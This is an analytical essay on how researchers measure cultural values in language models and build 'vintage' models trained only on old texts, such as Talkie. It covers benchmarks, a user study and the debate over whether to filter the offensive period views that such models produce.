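If models reproduce their training text, models from different countries might describe the same values differently. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave one of Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaires to the American models ChatGPT and Gemini and to DeepSeek, a Chinese model that he describes as trained mainly on Chinese text. All three gave high ratings to portraits of people who cared about others or nature. DeepSeek rated portraits of ambitious or powerful people lower than the other two did, as Segerer had predicted from the contrast between collectivist and individualist cultures. He had also predicted that DeepSeek would give special weight to caring about others, but it did not.

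The difference over ambition was barely statistically significant, and the models' explanations make it hard to interpret. DeepSeek refused to identify with a person who wants to impress others, explaining, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also denied having a personal desire to impress anyone, but it chose "a little like me", reasoning that its developers evaluated its performance. As Segerer acknowledges, the two answers may differ because the companies trained their chatbots to describe themselves differently, rather than because Chinese writers care less about ambition.

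Refusals are another sign of post-training. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) collected 699 statements on subjects such as immigration and gay rights from governments, news agencies and other institutions. The statements were in five languages and came from nine national settings. Chat models differed in which statements they refused to discuss, but they refused more often when the statement was in English or translated. A model might therefore discuss a question in Turkish but decline it in English, even if its corpus contained arguments about it in both languages.

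### Can anyone measure a model's culture?

Segerer's result depends on treating a model's questionnaire answers as evidence of something stable. Surveys of people already have trouble with questions that work differently in different countries. Models add another problem, because their answers may change when someone reorders the options or rephrases the instructions, even though the supposed culture has not changed. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, argue that questionnaires mostly test whether a model knows which answer goes with a culture. The values it expresses in an essay may be quite different.

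They checked this by steering a model towards one country's values and seeing whether different tests detected the change. The model's score on questions from the World Values Survey rose by 0.08 per cent. Its score on another multiple-choice test fell by 1.56 per cent, when it should have risen. Either the steering had failed or these tests could not detect it, but a test based on long texts did register a change of 5.6 per cent.

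Lee and colleagues designed that test, called DOVE. They collected about 15,000 essays, articles and blog posts by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, on 824 topics such as the qualities of a good partner, and had language models write about the same topics. A language model then identified the values expressed in each text and matched them to a codebook, a list of values the researchers had built with the help of other models. The procedure revises the codebook by splitting values that cover too many different things and merging values that overlap. For example, it merged "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety" into "Filial Devotion".

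Finally, the test calculates how much the model's mixture of values would have to change to match the human one. Suppose 60 per cent of the values in Korean essays concern devotion to parents. A model that writes about loyalty to relatives instead would need much less change than one that writes about personal freedom. Because the test compares whole mixtures, it includes minority values that a single average for each country would hide.

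Long texts are a more natural test than tick-box questions, since people mostly ask models to write things, but the results so far are modest. Lee and colleagues compared each test's scores for 12 models with how well those models recognised culturally harmful content. The average correlation was 0.32 for DOVE, 0.24 for the best alternative and 0.16 for the World Values Survey questions. A correlation of 0.32 would account for only about a tenth of the variation, and a model could be good at spotting Korean insults without expressing Korean values. DOVE did slightly worse than the survey on a measure of whether a test separates similar cultures from dissimilar ones.

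DOVE also describes values from a particular point of view. People who publish essays are not a representative sample of Japan or China. The codebook is partly based on texts written by GPT-4o and two other models, so the list of values used to judge models partly reflects the output of models. A person or a program also merged respect for parents and piety towards them into one value. Four annotators with backgrounds in psychology checked samples of the coding and found it adequate, but the thousands of essay writers had no chance to object to how the program had labelled them.

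### Asking people directly

Developers could instead ask people what they value and train models on the answers. An earlier project invited people to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and one statement with broad support was "The AI should be fun". Klingefjord and colleagues object that such lists mix up values, policies, goals and vague hopes. They borrow their definition of a value from Charles Taylor, the philosopher who wanted a language for contrasting ways of life. On this definition, a value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. For someone picking a restaurant in which to see an old friend, "quiet enough for a real conversation" may express a value, while "open tonight" is only a practical requirement.

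They tried their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive requests for advice, including one about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person about what a good reply should attend to and turned the answer into a "values card". Participants then saw pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. These judgments form a moral graph, in which each link runs from one card to another that people judged wiser in a particular context. Cards from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had told the other participants to treat them as experts.

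Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. These figures are high for such topics. But about 55 of the 500 did not feel well represented, and the overall percentage doesn't show whether they had something in common, such as a religion.

The method has an advantage over every account that somebody else wrote, because the participants could read their own cards and say whether they endorsed them, as most did. The slaves of Saint-Domingue never had the chance to review what was written about them, and the villagers described in most ethnographies got that chance too late.

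Some narration remains, however, because the researchers chose the three requests and defined what could count as an answer. Their definition excludes slogans such as "pro-life", which they regard as ideological commitments. In one example, they contrast the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with a real participant's criterion, which is to help the person find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A liberal could easily accept that criterion, but a Catholic who thinks God gave the Church its authority might say that it leaves out exactly what he believes. The card may still be accurate about the participant who approved it, but it would be a poor description of the rule.

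The graph also resembles a story, because each link moves from one value to a wiser one. People who think moral growth means learning to balance considerations will find this natural, but those who think it means holding to what they were taught may not, though they could always vote for the older value.

The chatbot learned from existing accounts how people usually talk about what matters to them. It probably phrases a value more smoothly than most of the people it interviews. A participant who struggles to explain herself might accept its version because it sounds better than hers, much as Wu and Piper's readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to the ones people had written.

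## What models trained on old texts can say about past values

The dead cannot approve a card describing their values, so some researchers train a model only on text from before a chosen date and then ask it questions. These historical, or vintage, language models seem to show past values without a later writer's interpretation. An ordinary chatbot told to answer as a Victorian has already been trained on text about both world wars. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget what came next. They named their own family of models Ranke-4B, after the historian who wanted to show what actually happened.

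Training a modern model further on old books doesn't solve the problem either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that readers could still tell the output of such models from genuine period prose. The newer projects therefore train models from scratch on old texts.

### Building Talkie

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest historical model they knew of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. They used only English texts because they are native speakers and could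 check the sources themselves.

Keeping later text out was difficult. Scanned books can have wrong dates, and an old novel may come with a modern editor's introduction, which often judges the novel's morals by modern standards. The team wrote a program to detect anachronisms, but it missed some, and Talkie has learned details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also found that the newest software for turning page images into text, which makes fewer mistakes than older programs, sometimes inserted modern facts.

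Post-training usually relies on modern sample conversations, which would have taught Talkie modern manners. The team instead made questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of poems and fables. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model, to grade Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie to give answers that scored higher. Its average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and another Claude model.

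So a later perspective does influence Talkie, at least in a small way. Claude graded how well the answers followed instructions, not their morals, but a modern idea of a good answer may bring in modern habits of tact or balance. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this stage made Talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After it, a smaller version answered in the style of an internet list. They hope to use historical models as judges in future.

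Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained their model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent from one collection of Harvard library books. When they trained it to answer questions, they accepted only answers built from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a question strongly influences what counts as an answer.

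Old Chinese books present a more basic problem, because the open collections don't give their dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then used a modern model to sort the books again and kept 12,262, but later checks found at least four that seem to date from after 1840. The coverage of the model trained on these books ends nearer 1820, because the court chronicles that dominate its late material stop then.

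### Whom Talkie resembles

In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura), the historian Benjamin Breen describes testing Talkie as a volunteer before its release. He asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. It sometimes named Herbert Hoover as president of the United States, but in one answer it named James Buchanan and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. Someone who asks Talkie what people thought of divorce in 1930 may therefore get an opinion from 1860, or a mixture that nobody ever held.

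Breen also asked Talkie 70 times for its profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, and surprisingly often placed them in London. The professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor. Breen thinks these correspond to the well-off, literate people who published in English in the nineteenth century. A compositor was probably not well off, but he worked with text every day, setting type for a printer.

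Talkie's self-description doesn't measure how many of its authors were men, and many of the gentlemen in its training data were presumably invented for letter-writing manuals. Word counts are more direct evidence. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a smaller model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and found about five masculine pronouns in those texts for every feminine one.

Breen attributes part of Talkie's character to the etiquette manuals. He says the model had a good knowledge of the 1920s before it was trained on them, but the chatbot belongs in a late Victorian parlour. He wonders what it would be like if its makers had used transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Both are genuine sources for the period, but the choice between them could make a large difference to the chatbot's apparent values. An etiquette manual records how its author thought respectable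 people should behave, whereas a court transcript records people who broke the rules and the excuses they expected a jury to accept.

Breen is enthusiastic about these models but doesn't think they can replace historical sources or reveal what Abraham Lincoln privately felt. He would use them to explore what he calls a period's "mental furniture", meaning the assumptions and authorities its writers took for granted.

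### A thumb on the scale

When a user asked Talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child, it answered no, and added that black professors should teach only black pupils. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, an article by Polay, Farr and Jack on the Canadian website Active History, reproduces this answer. The article reports that Talkie's makers declined to train it not to give such answers, and described such guardrails as putting their "thumb on the scale".

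Talkie's makers have a serious case for not training it to give acceptable answers. They warn in their announcement that it reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend users. Training it to be acceptable would have made its answers reflect what people in 2026 wish people in 1930 had thought. Grigorian and Yaghoobian defend a similar policy, which they call archival honesty. They argue that a model that refuses to produce racist or imperialist text is useless for studying racism and empire, and they call modern safety filters a form of "historical revisionism". In their own model, the word "progress" is close to "dominion", and they want to keep this association so that critics of empire can examine it. A reader who saw only polite refusals might also think the past was much more like the present than it was.

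Polay and colleagues reply that the makers had already biased the model by choosing its corpus. Talkie seems to have learned only from printed English, which excludes handwritten letters and anything in other languages. Most of the writers it learned from were probably upper-class white men. One of the makers told a podcast that 1930 was the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches", and the critics take this as a sign that the team used what was easy to get. Farr says she met two of the makers five months before the release and asked what they would include and how they would acknowledge the gaps, but they showed only vague interest. Historians have worked for decades to recover the lives of enslaved people from colonial ledgers, and Indigenous histories from oral tradition. The critics think Talkie sidelines this work and again gives the most prominence to the people whose words were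 best preserved.

Polay and colleagues also object to the chatbot itself. Talkie has told a user that women are intellectually inferior to men. Someone who believes she is talking to "an LM from 1930" has no reason to suspect that people in 1930 disagreed about this. After the release, the makers added a program that hides some exchanges behind a warning that they are potentially inappropriate, with a button to show them anyway. Polay and colleagues say that an accurate notice would describe the answer as incomplete and, at best, a narrow view of the past.

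The critics are right that the corpus is unbalanced. Trouillot thought silences enter history at several moments, including when an archive is assembled, and even people who build these models accept something like this. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning from a researcher named Ahmad that historical models are "never neutral reconstructions of the past". But guardrails would not correct the imbalance. If Talkie refused to answer the question about the professor, the views of black parents of the time would still be missing, and readers would also lose evidence of what white authors published.

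A more representative corpus would help, but Polay and colleagues acknowledge that the sources needed for anything like a full archive don't exist in machine-readable form. Two of their other proposals seem more practical. The makers could release the training data, so that others can find out who wrote it, and they could change the notice. The critics want it to state whose answer the reader is probably getting, without condemning or endorsing that answer.

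Polay and colleagues also go beyond the evidence when they describe the belief in women's inferiority as largely held by the white elite. Printed sources can show that elite men published this belief, but not how many farm labourers shared it.

### Texts, discourse and populations

Thierry Poibeau, in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, offers a way to keep such claims apart. He argues that these models represent neither past minds nor past populations. They represent the structure of the texts that survive, which depends on who could write, which genres they used and what later people kept. He distinguishes claims about texts, claims about discourse and claims about populations, and arranges them as a ladder. Applied to the statement "people in 1900 valued thrift", his levels might look like this:

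| Level | A claim about thrift | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Surviving English texts from around 1900 often praise thrift | A model's probabilities, or a count of words, for texts from those years |
| Discourse | Authors could praise thrift without giving a reason, but had to defend spending | The same pattern in sermons, novels, advertisements and newspapers |
| Populations | Most people in 1900 valued thrift | Savings accounts, household budgets, pawnshop records, private letters |

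A model can help with the first claim. A researcher could give it the words "Thrift is a" and compare the probabilities of "virtue" and "vice". She would still need a way to keep it to 1900, and Breen's results suggest that Talkie drifts. For the second claim, she also needs to know whether the praise was routine, as Skinner asked about the advice to Renaissance princes. A model could help here too, because it was trained on far more sermons and advertisements than she will ever read. But if its makers had used household manuals to train it to converse, it might make praise of thrift look more routine than it was.

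The third claim needs evidence from outside publishing. Most people who wrote advice about saving had something to save, and if they kept repeating it, that may be because their readers were ignoring it. A family that never wasted food may have had no choice, and a housemaid may have thought her thrifty employer was stingy. Most people alive in 1900 didn't read English, so Talkie's corpus can't show what people as a whole valued. Users who ask Talkie what people thought are nearly always asking for a claim of the third kind, but the answers they get support, at best, a claim of the first or second.

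### Checking models against period texts

Claims about texts and discourse can at least be tested. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and a formerly enslaved man's autobiography. They avoided famous authors, whose work the models might have memorised. Most questions specify a social context as well as a date. They point out that people in 1876 differed among themselves as much as people in 2026 do, so there was never a single Victorian point of view.

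One question, for example, asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, might have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves, and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers is a real text from a British government commission of 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit. A model that offered the commission's view as what people thought at the time would get the question wrong.

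Underwood and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the first, they gave a model several possible answers and measured which one it assigned the highest probability. Talkie did best on this test. On questions that call for a passage of writing, it ranked the genuine answer first about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a twin model its makers trained on the modern web. But each question came with three to seven wrong answers, so random guessing would have scored between 12 and 25 per cent.

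In the second test, the models wrote their own answers and Claude models judged them, mostly by comparing them with period texts and known bad answers. The researchers set the scale so that genuine passages would average 90. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored highest for writing in a given context, at 71.7, followed by the newer GPT-6 Astra at 71.4. Talkie scored 32.9. Six human readers also compared pairs of answers, and their preferences broadly agreed with the scores.

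The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the questions with the wrong social contexts. Its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, its score for filling gaps in passages fell by about six points, and its knowledge score fell by about seven. This shows that the model was using the contexts. But it kept four-fifths of its writing score while imitating the wrong sort of person, so a good score doesn't prove that a model has captured a particular group's values.

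Even the best models tend towards caricature, exaggerating whatever differs most from present-day norms. They can usually write prose that a date-guessing program places within a few years of the target, but characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and the women are too pious. This is a serious fault in a source on past values, because readers usually ask about those values to find out how they differed from ours. A student who asked GPT-6 Astra about religion in an 1880s household might well come away thinking that the women talked about religion much more than they did.

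Underwood and colleagues are fairly optimistic. Writing scores have risen by 46 points since GPT-4o, and models that reason at length before answering could often recognise their own bad answers when shown them beside genuine ones. They suggest that the first convincing historical chatbot may be a model that knows much about later history and reflects on how the past differed from it, as Gadamer thought a reader must. If they are right, leaving later texts out of the training data was not the best way to get a more accurate account of past values.

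They still see a use for models like Talkie. A chatbot has to produce only one plausible answer, while a historian of manners might want to know how probable a piece of advice from 1910 would have been in another decade, country or genre. She could estimate this with a well-calibrated historical model, at least for published writing, though none of the models they tested was good enough yet. They add that a benchmark made from publications mostly represents elite experience, so even a perfect score would not show what the average person thought in 1850.

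### Changing people's minds about the past

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to Talkie would weaken the illusion of moral decline that Mastroianni and Gilbert had described. The study randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk to either Talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5 (119 people).

Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. They then tried to predict how their model would complete several sentences, guessing both the verdict and the reason. One sentence was about a married woman who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for the family. Participants also asked the model their own questions, then repeated the ratings.

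The average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. Yakura and colleagues report the differences between the groups as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

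| What changed more, or scored higher, with Talkie | *d* |
|---|---|
| Belief that people valued goodness more 100 years ago | 0.56 |
| Belief that people lived up to their values better 100 years ago | 0.39 |
| Feeling that the conversation had prompted new insight | 0.41 |
| Reconsidering one's own values (one part of the insight score) | 0.12 |

The last of these differences was small enough to be due to chance. Participants mostly said that they had kept their values but had become more aware that moral judgements depend on the period in which they are made.

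The researchers caution that Talkie is not a person from 1930 and that the results don't reveal what people believed then. The two models also differed in size, style and ability, and participants knew which kind they were talking to, so the effect can't be attributed to the 1930 cutoff alone. Comparing Talkie with its twin trained on the web would be a closer test. Participants gave their second ratings minutes after the conversation, and nobody knows whether the change lasted.

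The choice of topics is also a problem, and Yakura and colleagues accept that it may explain part of the effect. The twelve sentences concerned matters such as interracial marriage, contraception, abortion and gay teachers, and the models took opposite sides on ten of them. Participants also often asked Talkie about women and race in their own questions. They then rated how much people in the past had valued kindness and honesty. A participant could reasonably think that people who opposed interracial marriage were unkind, but she had learned nothing about their everyday honesty, such as whether they returned lost wallets.

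The study also made each model look more definite than it was. For each sentence, participants tried to match a single answer that the researchers had selected from about 25 attempts. Talkie's attempts on euthanasia and on hitting children had included answers on both sides. GPT-5.5 often didn't take a side, so the researchers restricted it to two options.

It is also unclear whether participants ended up with a more accurate view. Yakura and colleagues describe the change as a reduction of the illusion, but Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence about actual behaviour begins in 1965, so it can't show whether a rating of 5.49 or 4.66 is nearer the truth about people in the 1920s. In the best available check on Talkie's opinions, the researchers compared its verdicts on eight of the twelve topics with the majority view in the oldest Gallup polls they could use. The two agreed on five topics, where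 tossing a coin would match four on average. The polls date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have shifted by then, but the comparison gives little support for treating Talkie's verdicts as those of the public.

### Scoring progress

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated old texts as a record of moral improvement. They worried that models trained on today's opinions would reinforce today's moral mistakes, since people now may be as wrong about something as people once were about slavery. They wanted models to learn how moral beliefs improve over time. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to produce 18 models, a small one and a large one for each of nine centuries.

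They made these models by further training Llama 3, a modern model, so their thirteenth-century model had already been trained on text from the internet. Liu would say that such a model has no cutoff. They asked each model 5,104 questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers describing its values, which let them measure how similar any two models were.

One of their tests asks an AI system to follow people's changing values from century to century. Another asks it to anticipate where those values are going, and scores it roughly like this:

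score = Σ over centuries m of the highest similarity to any century k, where k ≥ m

Suppose there are only three centuries, and a system matches the values of one perfectly (similarity 1) and the others not at all (similarity 0). It scores 1 if it matches the first century, 2 if it matches the second, and 3 if it matches the third. The later the values it resembles, the higher its score. Qiu and colleagues call this a "measure of progress".

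They define moral progress as improvement in moral beliefs and practices, but their formula treats whatever came later as better. This is harmless for slavery, where nearly everyone agrees that the later view is right. It is a bigger problem for religion, whose prominence in their texts peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. If the models' values moved in the same direction, a system would score higher for becoming more secular. An atheist might accept that as progress, but a devout Catholic would call it a loss, even if they agreed about what the texts contain.

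Butterfield found the same assumption in Whig historians. It also works against the project's own purpose. The last of the nine centuries is ours, so a system gets the most credit for resembling the present, whose mistakes Qiu and colleagues hoped to escape. The benchmark has to rely on existing texts, since nobody has any from the twenty-second century, but its score can then show only how well a system predicts changes in values. Someone would have to decide separately which changes were improvements.

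Researchers working on later historical models have mostly dropped the idea of scoring progress. Levine and colleagues measure how improbable later events are according to Talkie, Luo and colleagues test whether their model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, and Liu investigates where the Chinese model's knowledge ends. Several researchers have still kept the idea of a series of models. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and Yakura and colleagues propose a series running from 1900 to 2000. If researchers trained each model in a series from scratch on similar kinds of text, a historian could ask each one about hitting children and see when published approval began to fall. A parent who still believes in smacking could accept the resulting curve as accurate, as long as it wasn't presented as a measure of progress.
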